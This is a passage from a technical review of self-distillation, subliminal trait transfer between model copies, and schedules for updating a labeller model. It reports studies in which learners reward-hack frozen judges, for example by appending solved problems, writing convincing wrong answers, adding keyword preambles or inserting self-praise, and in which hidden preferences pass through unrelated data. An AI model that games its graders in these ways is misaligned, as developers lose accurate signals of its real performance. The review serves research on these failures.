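The learner can also acquire a preference that is similar to the teacher's but not the same. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours in the same Qwen model and found strong transfer between similar colours.

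### What one small step guarantees

Cloud and colleagues explained the role of the shared start with a theorem. It makes three assumptions:

- The labeller and the learner start from the same weights, θ₀.
- The labeller takes one small gradient step on some trait, such as liking wolves. Its weights change by d = −ε∇L_trait(θ₀), where L_trait is low when a model has the trait.
- The learner takes one small gradient step towards the labeller's outputs, on any inputs at all.

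Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, work through a single-step case, and a simpler version of the algebra is enough to show the idea. Let J be the table of slopes that gives the change in each output for a small change in each weight. The labeller's outputs then differ from the learner's by about Jd. If the loss is half the squared difference, the learner's step is

s = ηJᵀJd

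and the changes it brings are

d · s = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

change in L_trait ≈ ∇L_trait · s = −(η/ε)‖Jd‖² ≤ 0

The learner's step therefore never points away from the labeller's change, and to first order it never weakens the trait. It strengthens the trait whenever the labeller's outputs on the chosen inputs reflect any of its change, meaning that Jd isn't zero, even if those inputs have nothing to do with the trait.

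A model with two weights, both starting at zero, shows why it matters that the learner and labeller start out the same. Its trait output is w₁ and its number output is w₁ + w₂. The labeller learns the trait by raising w₁ to 0.1, which also raises its number output to 0.1. The learner trains only on that number output and, with η = 0.5, moves both weights to 0.05. Its number output now matches the labeller's, and its trait output has risen half as much as the labeller's, to 0.05. A learner whose number output was w₂ − w₁ would fit the same label by moving w₁ to −0.05, which would lower its trait output. In a real network, the effect of changing a weight depends on the current weights, so training on the same label can move the trait output in opposite directions in two models with different weights.

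The guarantee covers only the learner's first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that over a longer run, the learner can fit the labels while moving in directions unrelated to the trait, particularly once the labeller has moved far from their shared starting point.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer runs on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs. They trained the labeller on the digits, then trained a learner with the same starting weights to match only the three spare outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 repetitions, the learner classified an average of 55.28% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. Single runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

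At each step, the researchers compared the gradient from the spare outputs with the gradient that would have improved digit recognition. The two were almost perpendicular, with a mean cosine of 0.0075 (1 would mean the same direction), but the cosine was positive on 78% of steps. When the researchers removed the part of each update that pointed towards better digit recognition, the learner matched the spare outputs as well as before but its accuracy fell to 10.14%, so in this network the small, persistent alignment produced the whole effect.

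### How far the effect extends

The effect is fragile in language models. Nief and colleagues trained their learner with Qwen's standard system prompt, and when they tested it without that prompt, it named wolves in only 12.9% of answers. They got the 50.4% figure using LoRA at rank 32, and the effect was weaker at much lower and much higher ranks. It disappeared when they trained all the weights, so they call it an artefact of LoRA.

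Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a preference passed between copies of Pythia-160M, a small model with no instruction training, even when they trained all the weights with plain gradient descent. LoRA therefore isn't necessary for this transfer in general, although it may be in some models or at ordinary learning rates.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the labeller and the learner have to share a starting point. They used versions of Pythia-160M that differed in their initial random weights, in the order of the pretraining text, or in both. They compared the learners with controls trained on numbers from a labeller without the preference.

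| Labeller and learner | Runs that beat every control (%) | Median gain in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same random start, different text order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different random start, same text order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19 | 0.8 |

The effect doesn't require a shared starting point, but with number sequences, having one makes it far larger and more reliable. When the teacher and learner were different Pythia models, many of the largest gains came from long training that also damaged the learner's general language ability.

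When the labels were next-token distributions, the animal preference passed to every learner, and sharing a model with the labeller no longer gave a consistent advantage. In this test, the learner continued ordinary text, Tang and colleagues removed passages that mentioned the animal, and a frozen labeller scored the rest. A few hundred distinct texts, reused many times, gave about 90% of the effect of 20,000. Part of the preference passed directly, because a labeller with a preference for bears gives the word "bear" slightly more probability in many places. When Tang and colleagues kept only the labeller's ten most likely tokens at each position and removed animal names from the loss, the effect shrank sharply, but some of it remained between copies of the same model.

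Researchers still dispute how the numbers carry the preference. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compares the labeller to a random network that turns a preference into an arbitrary shift in its outputs, which only a model with the same internal structure can trace back to the preference. Its evidence is that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys the signal. But Tang and colleagues drew new numbers at random, matching only how often each number came first in the labeller's replies, and these kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia. In OLMo, another open model family, they kept 5% to 36%, so the mechanism seems to differ between models.

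### A possible pull back towards the frozen copy

At the start of training, a frozen copy that reads the same text as the learner has no trait to pass on, because the two have the same weights. If other training then changes the learner, the copy can have traits that the learner has lost. For example, a developer might train a model to stop flattering users and, in the same run, train it on mathematics labels from a copy that was made before the run and still tends to flatter.

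Let θₜ be the learner's current weights and r = θ₀ − θₜ the change that would take it back to the frozen copy. If both copies read the same input, the algebra above gives a learner step of about ηJᵀJr, and

r · s = η‖Jr‖² ≥ 0

where J now holds the slopes at θₜ. The mathematics labels would pull the learner back towards its old weights, and perhaps towards its old flattery, though nothing in them mentions users or praise.

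This is an inference that none of the experiments described here tests directly. The algebra holds only while the learner is still close to θ₀. Even then, it shows only that the weights move back overall, not that any particular disposition returns, because after many updates r is no longer a single gradient step on one trait. A worked solution in the labeller's context also contributes to the update, and may move the weights in a different direction.

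Kitkana and Arora ran the closest test of a pull towards a frozen copy. While training their learner on the spare outputs, they added a penalty for departing from the starting model. The penalty was at full strength for the first of five passes through the data, then faded to zero. Digit recognition improved more slowly with the penalty, but final accuracy still reached 48.97%, compared with 55.28% without it. The penalty and the training acted on the same spare outputs, so the slowdown may simply reflect their opposing targets.

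Tang and colleagues' results make the inference somewhat more plausible for language models. They instilled a preference in copies of Pythia-160M from an earlier point in pretraining. Training later versions of the same model on numbers from these copies induced the preference in them too, in some cases more strongly than in the earlier version. An old copy can therefore still influence a model that has since changed. But the later versions had not previously had the preference trained out of them. A direct test would train a trait out of a model, then train the model on unrelated labels from a copy made either before or after the removal, and check whether the trait returns only with labels from the older copy.

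## When the frozen copy is a judge that can be gamed

With answers stored before training, the reward for a new solution y to problem x is

r(x, y) = 1 if y ends in the stored answer a(x), and 0 otherwise

Nothing the learner writes can change a(x). If the labeller instead reads each new solution and scores it, the reward is

r(x, y) = J(x, y; θ₀)

A labeller used this way is a frozen judge, J. It scores any text the learner could write, including kinds the copy never saw before training began, and some bad texts will get high scores.

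Reward hacking means raising the reward without getting better at the task the reward is supposed to measure. It doesn't require a plan, because reinforcement learning reinforces whatever scores above average. If a phrase happens to raise the judge's score, it becomes more common, just as a correct method would. A learner that answers "0" to everything when the labels are majority votes among its own current answers also hacks its reward, but by changing the labels. With a frozen judge, the learner changes only the text that the judge reads.

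### A confidence score that the learner inflated

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used a model's confidence as its only reward. (Their work is separate from the on-policy method of Zhao, Xie and colleagues.) Their measure, self-certainty, is the average divergence between a uniform distribution U over the vocabulary V and the scoring model's next-token distribution p. For an output o to a question q,

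self-certainty(o | q) = (1/|o|) Σᵢ KL( U ‖ p(· | q, o_<i) ) = −(1/(|o|·|V|)) Σᵢ Σⱼ log( |V| · p(j | q, o_<i) )

where i runs over the tokens of the output and j over the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a self-certainty of 0, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.51, and 0.99 and 0.01 give 1.61. The true answer appears nowhere in the formula.

This score replaced the correct-answer reward in GRPO. When the learner scored itself live, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on 500 held-out MATH problems rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for a model trained on true answers.

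A comparison run used a frozen scorer, the unchanged base model, instead of this live one. Around the 100th update, the learner in the frozen-scorer run began adding a second, already solved problem to its answers. Its responses became much longer and its accuracy on validation problems collapsed, while the run with the live scorer stayed stable.

An extra problem can raise the score because self-certainty is an average over tokens. Suppose a 200-token solution averages 0.5, and the learner adds 200 tokens of an easy, familiar problem that average 1.5. The total rises to 1.0, although the solution is no better. (These numbers are invented.)

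The live scorer wasn't always stable either. The same recipe collapsed at the start of training on Qwen2.5-7B. Even before training, that model tended to continue to an unrelated problem after solving the given one, and training strengthened this tendency. Zhao, Kang and colleagues got a stable run by simplifying the prompt, lowering the learning rate and sampling sixteen responses per problem instead of seven. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found broader problems with live self-scoring. It tested three self-rewarding methods, including live majority voting and a reward for low entropy, and all three collapsed on both of its training sets.

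### Why stored answers held and the frozen scorer failed

Shafayat and colleagues found that answers stored before training were steadier than live votes. For confidence scores, Zhao, Kang and colleagues found that the live version was steadier.

The two results are consistent if what matters is whether the label can change with the learner's text. Under stored answers, appending a solved problem earns no reward, because only the final answer counts. Stored labels reward a wrong answer only if it matches a wrong stored answer, whereas a frozen scorer can reward almost any text.

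This explanation is partly inference. The experiments used different data and different kinds of reward, so neither isolates the cause. It is also unclear why the live scorer kept working. Perhaps the learner becomes more certain of its ordinary solutions as it trains, so appending an easy problem raises the average by less.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a more direct test. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered school mathematics problems from the GSM8K set and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. It was then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou kept accuracy low by making the model answer in a format that suppressed reasoning. After training, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, but accuracy fell slightly, from 20.9% to 20.2%.

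Zhou then had the judge solve each problem without seeing the learner's answer, and accept that answer only if it matched the judge's own. In the audit, this version of the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The learner's text can't influence a solution written this way, so the solution works like a stored answer. The task and the training method were the same in both versions, so this is good evidence that the hacking was possible because the judge saw the learner's text.

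But the blind solver was right on about 93% of the problems, so its labels were much better than the learner's own short answers. The learner's accuracy also stayed roughly flat, so although the new reward prevented hacking, the learner learned little from it.

Hiding the learner's answer from the judge was unnecessary. When the judge could see that answer but had to write down its own first, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers. When it was instead told to recompute the solution and reject if uncertain, it still accepted 71.9%.

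### Wrong answers that become more convincing

In Zhou's main experiment, the judge's weights changed during training, so it might have become more lenient. To check, Zhou had a frozen copy of the starting model judge wrong answers the model gave before and after training. The share it accepted rose from 65% to 89% for the four-billion-parameter model and from 44% to 93% for an eight-billion-parameter one. Since the frozen judge stayed the same, the wrong answers must have become more convincing.

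How far a judge can overstate a learner's accuracy depends on how often the learner is wrong. Let a be the learner's accuracy, t the share of right answers that the judge accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

share accepted = a·t + (1 − a)·f

Since t and f can't exceed 1, the share accepted can exceed the true accuracy by at most 1 − a. A learner that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points of false credit, but one that is right 20% of the time can gain up to 80. When Zhou let the models reason step by step, their accuracy before training was 76% to 88%, and the gap was only 8.6 to 12.5 points. The risk is therefore greatest on problems the learner usually gets wrong, where a developer most needs a training signal.

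The model doesn't always learn to exploit the judge's weakness. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B, and the judge's acceptance rate rose significantly in only three of the runs.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained learners with GRPO against frozen judges. The learner in the table below was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had first trained on 2,000 worked GSM8K solutions. Each judge read a problem and a solution, and the reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct. The table shows results on 200 held-out problems before GRPO training and after 150 steps.

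| Source of the reward | Answers the judge accepts (%) | Answers that are right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 78 → 99 | 61 → 43 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 69 → 90 | 61 → 59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66 → 78 | 61 → 61 |
| True answers | none | 61 → 65 |

The smallest judge is the closest to a frozen copy of the learner. It had different weights, but it came from the same model family, had the same number of parameters and solved about as many of the problems (60.5%). Training against it made the learner worse. The same recipe improved the learner when it used true answers, with a gain of 5.4 points on a larger set of 500 problems.

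Most of the accepted errors Wang describes were fluent solutions containing a mistake. In one, the learner correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then added these to get 31 instead of 41, and the seven-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer. Across 12 pairings of judge and learner, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less badly. Wang did not penalize the learner for moving away from the starting model, and such a penalty might have slowed the decline.

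A frozen judge can be good enough if it has no serious errors on the behavior that training produces. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested frozen reward models on seven reinforcement-learning tasks, none involving language models. In five, the agent did as well as one trained on the true reward. The agent failed where the reward model contained errors.

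### Preferences labelled by a copy

Many tasks have no single right answer, so developers have a model choose the better of two responses. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained a harmless assistant this way at Anthropic. The assistant wrote two responses to each harmful prompt. A second model, usually a pretrained one and not a copy of the assistant, used one of 16 written principles to choose the less harmful response. The probabilities it assigned to the two responses became the label. Bai and colleagues combined 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a preference model on them, and used its scores as the reward for training the assistant.

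The labels in this method are stored, but the preference model trained on them scores new responses, so it acts as a frozen judge. Bai and colleagues found that too much training against this model produced overly harsh responses and stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tested the case in which the judge is an exact copy of the starting model. The model was the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2. For each response, the frozen copy gave a probability to every score from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average score weighted by those probabilities:

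s(y | x) = Σᵢ i · P(i | y, x)

Human raters preferred the trained model's helpful dialogue to the starting model's 66% of the time, so the frozen judge's success here does not depend on another model's evaluation. Responses tend to get longer after this kind of training, which can sway raters, but Lee and colleagues' models trained on AI preferences still did better than the baseline after a correction for length.

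The labels didn't have to be very accurate to improve the model. On summaries, labels from the smallest PaLM 2 matched human preferences only 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the largest. Yet raters preferred a model trained on the smallest one's labels to the baseline 68% of the time. In that test, the labeller and the learner were the same size but had different weights.

Lee and colleagues also argued that direct scoring avoids a problem with separate reward models, which go "stale" as the learner's responses become less like the ones the reward models were trained on. (Label staleness is different and means that a statement about the model has become false.) Direct scoring does remove the reward model's narrow training set, but the judge's weights are still fixed, and the later experiments with frozen scorers show that new text can mislead such a judge too.

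AI preferences are still used in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes using them either to train a reward model or to train the learner directly. Recent technical reports, however, combine judges with checks that are harder to game. In the software tasks of the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the reward comes from running tests on the learner's code. A model judge then inspects the submissions that pass, and any it classifies as hacks get no reward, so fooling the judge can't earn a reward for code that fails the tests.

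*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that learns to predict how a software environment will respond to an agent. The model could raise its scores by inserting self-praise into its predictions, so the developers tied part of the reward to a rule-based check that a judge's biases can't affect.

Another option is a judge that reasons before giving its score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), learners trained against judges that didn't reason showed severe reward hacking. Those trained against reasoning judges kept improving when scored by gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model. But the larger model may be fooled too, since Zhou found that the wrong answers a model gave after training often fooled larger judges. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model accepted 57% of the smaller model's wrong answers before training and 77% after it.

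### A judge that changes with the learner

A frozen judge can't become more skilled. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) raised this objection to fixed reward models in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. In their method, a model writes several responses to each prompt, scores them itself, and trains on pairs of high- and low-scoring responses. The trained model then does both jobs in the next round. They reported that three rounds with Llama 2 70B improved both how well the model followed instructions and how well it judged responses. The final model outranked Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a version of GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard, which also uses a language model as judge.

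Later work found that the model's judging doesn't necessarily keep improving. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) ran a version of the method for four rounds and measured how often the judge agreed with human preferences. Agreement was 63.0% after the first round, then 64.1%, 60.2% and 61.5%. With the paper's own method, which adds training on the quality of the model's judgments, agreement also peaked in the second round, at 66.6%, before falling to 63.0%.

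The training signal can also weaken. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that as Llama-3.1-8B went through self-rewarding, the gap between GPT-4o-mini's scores for the preferred and rejected responses shrank ninefold. The learner was left with pairs of nearly equal quality.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) shows theoretically that if the starting model spreads its probability almost evenly over a very large number of responses, a single self-rewarding update can't reliably improve it, whatever the algorithm. A frozen copy of such a model would be no better a judge than the model itself.

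Some evidence favours judges that change. *J-Zero* (2026) adapts its judge alongside the learner, and the judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, a test for reward models, rose from 92.61% to 93.95%. The gain is small, and this fixed test doesn't measure how well the judge resists text written to game it. Few studies outside the work on self-certainty compare the same judge frozen and live. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), for instance, a model learned moral argument from its own verdicts, but the researchers couldn't tell whether self-judgment had caused the changes in its style because they had no run with a fixed judge.

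### From self-preference to a direction for training

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own writing over that of other models. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) studied how it relates to a model's ability to recognise its own text. *UDA* (2025) compared the scores models gave their own answers with other judges' scores for the same answers. The differences ranged from −38% to +90%, so the bias varies widely and some models underrate themselves.

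A judge may score its own answer highly because the answer is better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a trusted judgment of each answer's quality and counts only the remainder as self-preference. Scores can also depend on who the judge is told wrote the text. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), authorship labels biased judges in both directions.

When a frozen copy judges the learner, every candidate comes from the learner, so self-preference affects training only if the copy gives some candidates a larger bonus than others. An equal bonus would cancel when GRPO subtracts the group's average. The copy would probably give a larger bonus to candidates that sound more like its own writing, and training would then pull the learner towards the copy's style. None of these studies tests whether this happens.

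The same arithmetic applies to any fixed bias. Let the judge's score be

J = Q + b·f

where Q is the true quality of a response, f is 1 if it contains some feature, such as a self-praising phrase, and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the judge's bonus for that feature. Suppose eight responses are equally good and two of them contain the phrase. GRPO then gives the two responses +1.73 each and the other six −0.58, whether b is 0.01 or 0.5, because dividing by the spread cancels the size of the bias. If the responses differ in quality, those differences add to the spread and a small bias counts for little. As a learner's responses become equally good, however, even a slight bias can determine the update. Since the judge never changes, the bias pushes the same way every time.

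A penalty for moving away from the starting model limits how far this goes. If training maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, the best possible learner gives each response a probability proportional to

p_θ₀(y | x) · exp(J(x, y; θ₀)/β)

For responses of equal quality, this multiplies the odds of the phrase by exp(b/β). With b = 0.2 and β = 0.05, the factor is about 55, so a phrase that appeared in 1% of responses before training appears in 36% after it. If β is 0.02 instead, the factor is about 22,000, and nearly every response contains the phrase.

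This kind of reward hacking can happen without any change to a model's weights. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser rewrote the instructions given to a model while a judge scored the explanations the model wrote. The judge gave extra weight to certain technical keywords, so the optimiser added a standard preamble full of them to every explanation. The judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories its developers used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

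## Whether and when to update the labeller

A developer can update the labeller towards the learner during training, in small steps or occasional jumps, instead of keeping it frozen. Several groups have compared such schedules, mostly for labellers that receive extra context and score the learner's text token by token, but they rank the schedules differently.

### Four schedules

Let φ be the labeller's weights and θ the learner's. Both start at θ₀.

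| Schedule | Labeller's weights after step t |
|---|---|
| Never updated (frozen labeller) | φₜ = θ₀ |
| Updated every step (live labeller) | φₜ = θₜ |
| Moving average | φₜ = (1 − α)φₜ₋₁ + αθₜ |
| Periodic refresh | φₜ = θₜ if t is a multiple of M, otherwise φₜ = φₜ₋₁ |

Here α is the share of the learner's weights that the labeller takes on at each step. Tarvainen and Valpola used α for the share of its own weights that the labeller keeps, so their 0.999 is 0.001 in this notation.

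A partial refresh, φ ← (1 − γ)φ + γθ every k steps, covers all four cases. Setting γ to 0 freezes the labeller, and setting both γ and k to 1 makes it live. Setting k to 1 and γ between 0 and 1 gives a moving average, and setting γ to 1 and k above 1 gives a periodic refresh.

A refreshed labeller is always a model that the learner once was. A moving-average labeller blends weights from many steps:

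φₜ = (1 − α)ᵗ θ₀ + α Σₖ (1 − α)ᵏ θₜ₋ₖ

where k runs from 0 to t − 1. The average lag behind the learner settles at (1 − α)/α steps, which is 24 for α = 0.04. With a refresh every M steps, the lag runs from 0 to M − 1 and averages (M − 1)/2, or 24.5 for M = 50. By this measure the two schedules are equally slow. But α = 0.04 is less cautious than it looks, because after 100 steps the original weights make up only 0.96¹⁰⁰, or 1.7%, of the blend.

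Every schedule except the live one needs memory for a second set of weights. If the developer stored the labels before training, updating the labeller has no effect until it relabels the inputs.

### How updates compound the effect of extra context

When the two copies have the same weights, only their inputs differ. Suppose the extra context raises the labeller's log-odds for some wording by a fixed amount c, and the learner matches its labeller within one step. (The log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the wording's probability.) With a frozen labeller, the learner's log-odds rise by c and then stay there. A live labeller has the learner's new weights and still sees the context, so its log-odds are again c higher than the learner's, and the learner's rise by c at every step. With a moving-average labeller, the labeller's log-odds rise by αc per step, and with a refreshed one, they rise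 by c every M steps.

| Schedule | Learner's total shift after 100 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 1c | 1c |
| Refresh every 50 steps | 2c | 6c |
| Moving average, α = 0.04 | 5c | 13c |
| Refresh every 10 steps | 10c | 30c |
| Live | 100c | 300c |

This model is deliberately crude, since real learners take longer to catch up and c shrinks once the learner has absorbed what the context can teach. It still shows why updating can help or harm. Further updates let the learner move further in whichever direction the context shifts the labeller, whether that is towards a correct method or away from useful words such as "wait" and "hmm". The moving average also advances twice as fast as the refresh every 50 steps, even though their average lag is the same, so matching two schedules by lag doesn't make them equivalent.

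### Results in favour of a moving average

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) gave the labeller an expert's demonstration for each prompt and compared a frozen labeller, a live one and a moving average. Training with the frozen labeller was stable, but the learner consistently did worse because, they explain, the labeller didn't reflect what the learner had gained. With the live labeller, small random changes in token probabilities fed back into the labels and grew until training diverged. The moving average was stable and gave the best final performance.

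That explanation may not hold for every task. In their tool-use data, the model has to pick the right software call for a request. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the examples alone and 100% with the demonstration in its context, so an updated labeller couldn't be more accurate. If an updated labeller still produces better results on such a task, the reason must be something other than accuracy, perhaps how well it scores text that no longer resembles the original model's.

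*It Takes Two* (2026) also favours a moving average. It trains assistants to pass on only the private information that a task requires. The model first writes reasons for and against disclosing each item. One labeller is then given the reasons for, another is given the reasons against, and the learner trains towards both. The main measure is the share of responses that include everything needed and nothing else.

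| Labeller for Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Nothing private leaked (%) | Everything needed included (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own copy, moving average | 85.2 | 64.1 | 55.3 |
| Own copy, no moving average | 74.0 | 65.2 | 47.1 |
| Fixed Qwen3-32B | 75.9 | 66.0 | 51.2 |

The paper says the labeller goes stale without the moving average, so the second row appears to show a frozen copy. Updating the labeller to track the learner helped more than using a fixed labeller eight times as large. Nearly all of the gain came from leaking less, while the share of responses with all the needed information fell slightly.

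The researchers kept the checkpoint with the highest combined score on a separate evaluation set, so this comparison wouldn't have shown any decline that the moving average caused late in training.

### Results in favour of a frozen labeller

The self-distillation method of Hübotter and colleagues normally updates the labeller using a moving average with α = 0.05. When Kim and colleagues applied the method to mathematics, freezing the labeller worked better. With α = 0.05, the responses of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B shortened more sharply and its accuracy fell further than with a frozen labeller. Kim and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which the learner becomes more confident, the updates make the labeller more confident too, and the labeller then trains the learner to be even more confident.

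Kim and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B in thinking mode with a frozen labeller. Its responses first became much shorter and then lengthened slightly. They attribute the lengthening to the labeller's context, since shorter solutions give the labeller less information and so suppress fewer expressions of doubt.

In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried α at 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 with the same method. In mathematics training, 0.01 gave the best overall results and 0.05 the worst. In tool-use training, the frozen labeller (α = 0) was best, though 0.05 was competitive. At 0.02 and 0.05, the learner's entropy and its divergence from the labeller both rose late in mathematics training.

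They also trained separate models on four subjects, for 50 steps each (20 for coding). They tested every model on its own subject and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which the model scored 62.9% before training. The mathematics test combines the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions.

| Training subject | Own subject, before (%) | Own subject, frozen (%) | Own subject, α = 0.05 (%) | GPQA, frozen (%) | GPQA, α = 0.05 (%) |
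|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 32.7 | 56.4 | 34.4 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| Science | 50.5 | 69.5 | 72.3 | 61.6 | 57.4 |
| Tool use | 48.9 | 55.5 | 52.8 | 60.7 | 57.4 |
| Coding | 56.4 | 64.2 | 62.1 | 60.3 | 58.3 |

The moving average did better only on science. On GPQA, the learner scored lower after training with either labeller than it had before, and the moving average caused the larger drop in all four cases. A developer who tested the science model only on its own subject would therefore choose the moving average and miss the larger drop on GPQA.

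Freezing the labeller didn't prevent forgetting when Wang and colleagues trained one model on the four subjects in sequence. With α = 0.05, the model collapsed after the third subject and its scores stayed near zero. With a frozen labeller, it avoided total collapse but finished at 34.4% in mathematics and 9.9% in tool use, where it had scored 48.9% before any training. With GRPO, the model finished above its starting score in every category.

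### Holding the labeller still between updates

A moving average changes two things at once. It makes the labeller more recent, and it makes the labels shift a little at every step. Wang and colleagues separated these effects by updating the labeller only every ten steps and freezing it in between. For a fair comparison with a moving average, they chose the size of each update by

γ ≈ 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

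With α = 0.05 and k = 10, this gives 0.40, so if the learner does not change, ten small steps move the labeller about as far towards it as one partial refresh does.

| Labeller in mathematics training | AIME (%) | Average of five tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.7 | 67.4 |
| Frozen | 56.4 | 71.9 |
| Moving average, α = 0.05 | 34.4 | 65.3 |
| 40% refresh every 10 steps | 55.0 | 71.8 |
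| Full refresh every 10 steps | 57.5 | 72.9 |

The compounding model can't explain these results. In that model, the moving average and the partial refresh advance at nearly the same rate, 0.05c and 0.04c per step, yet their AIME scores differ by more than 20 points. A full refresh advances faster than either, at 0.1c per step, and scored highest. Keeping the labeller fixed for a while must therefore help by itself. Wang and colleagues suggest that when the labeller changes at every step, training repeatedly reinforces small fluctuations in it, because the labeller supplies a target for every token.

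The evidence that an updated labeller beats a frozen one is much weaker. The partial refresh only matched the frozen labeller, and the full refresh beat it on all five tests, but by an average of one point.

In Wang and colleagues' training curves, the divergence between the learner and a frozen labeller gradually fell. They take this to mean that the labeller was becoming outdated, though divergence also falls when a learner has learned most of what it can from its labeller. When the labeller was refreshed every ten steps, the divergence rose and fell in time with the refreshes and remained bounded.

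### Twelve schedules on chemistry questions

Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison in *When Should the Teacher Move?* (they are a different group from the Guo and colleagues who wrote *Introspective Coupling*). They trained Qwen3-8B on 1,890 multiple-choice chemistry questions and tested it on another 210. At each step, the learner made four attempts at each of 16 questions. The labeller then rescored each attempt after reading another attempt at the same question that had succeeded, or other feedback if there was none. The results after 100 steps were as follows.

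| Schedule | Test accuracy | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Live (M = 1) | stopped at step 16 | 0.49 |
| M = 2 | 0.225 | 5.23 |
| M = 3 | 0.673 | 3.66 |
| M = 4 | 0.656 | 4.01 |
| M = 5 | 0.653 | 3.55 |
| M = 8 | 0.596 | 2.64 |
| M = 10 | 0.669 | 0.84 |
| M = 20 | 0.629 | 0.70 |
| M = 50 | 0.755 | 0.42 |
| Frozen | 0.697 | 0.17 |
| Moving average, α = 0.1 | 0.645 | 2.25 |
| Moving average, α = 0.04 | 0.713 | 1.86 |

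The live labeller failed almost at once, as in the experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues. Response lengths grew so fast that Guo and colleagues stopped the run. The labeller with M = 2, which was never more than one step behind the learner, did nearly as badly.

They conclude that stability comes from periods in which the labeller is completely frozen, rather than from its average age, because α = 0.04 and M = 50 have about the same average lag, but the refresh (M = 50) gave higher accuracy and lower entropy.

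The entropy results support this better than the accuracy results do. Among the refresh schedules that finished, entropy mostly fell as the interval grew. Accuracy showed no such trend. Refreshing every three steps was more accurate than refreshing every 20, and the moving average with α = 0.04, which updates the labeller continuously, was more accurate than every refresh interval except 50.

The result for M = 50 also rests on very little updating. In a run of 100 steps, that labeller refreshes at steps 50 and 100, and the second refresh comes too late to affect training. With that single update, the model scored 0.058 higher than with a frozen labeller, a difference of about 12 of the 210 test questions. Guo and colleagues don't report how many times they ran this sweep, so some of the difference may be chance.

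### The same schedules over 300 steps

Longer training changed the ranking. "Frozen from step 100" in the table below means the researchers took the labeller in use at step 100 of the M = 50 run and kept it fixed afterwards.

| Schedule | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| M = 50 | 0.744 | 0.000 |
| Moving average, α = 0.04 | 0.798 | 0.713 |
| Frozen from the start | 0.738 | 0.725 |
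| Frozen from step 100 | 0.768 | 0.765 |
| Gated refresh | 0.809 | 0.806 |

The schedule that did best at 100 steps collapsed into repetitive text at step 189. Later refreshes copied the damaged learner into the labeller, so the model couldn't recover. Guo and colleagues trace the collapse to the refresh at step 150, when the learner's entropy was unusually high, at about 0.98. They say this refresh copied a temporarily unstable learner, and training towards that copy made the instability permanent.

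The timing fits this account only loosely. Accuracy peaked at step 187, two steps before the collapse and 37 steps after the supposedly harmful refresh at step 150. The run with a labeller frozen from step 100 skipped that refresh and all later ones, and it didn't collapse. This is better evidence, but it comes from a single run.

The collapse is well replicated. Guo and colleagues ran three schedules (M = 50, α = 0.04 and gated refresh) three times each on chemistry and three times each on biology. M = 50 collapsed in all six runs, between steps 189 and 230 on chemistry and between steps 120 and 170 on biology. The other two schedules never collapsed. On physics and tool use, M = 50 didn't collapse, though its tool-use accuracy fell from 0.612 to 0.467.

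The moving-average labeller declined more gradually. Its best accuracy on chemistry was well above the frozen labeller's, but its final accuracy was slightly lower, and its entropy rose to 3.0.

### Refreshing only after progress

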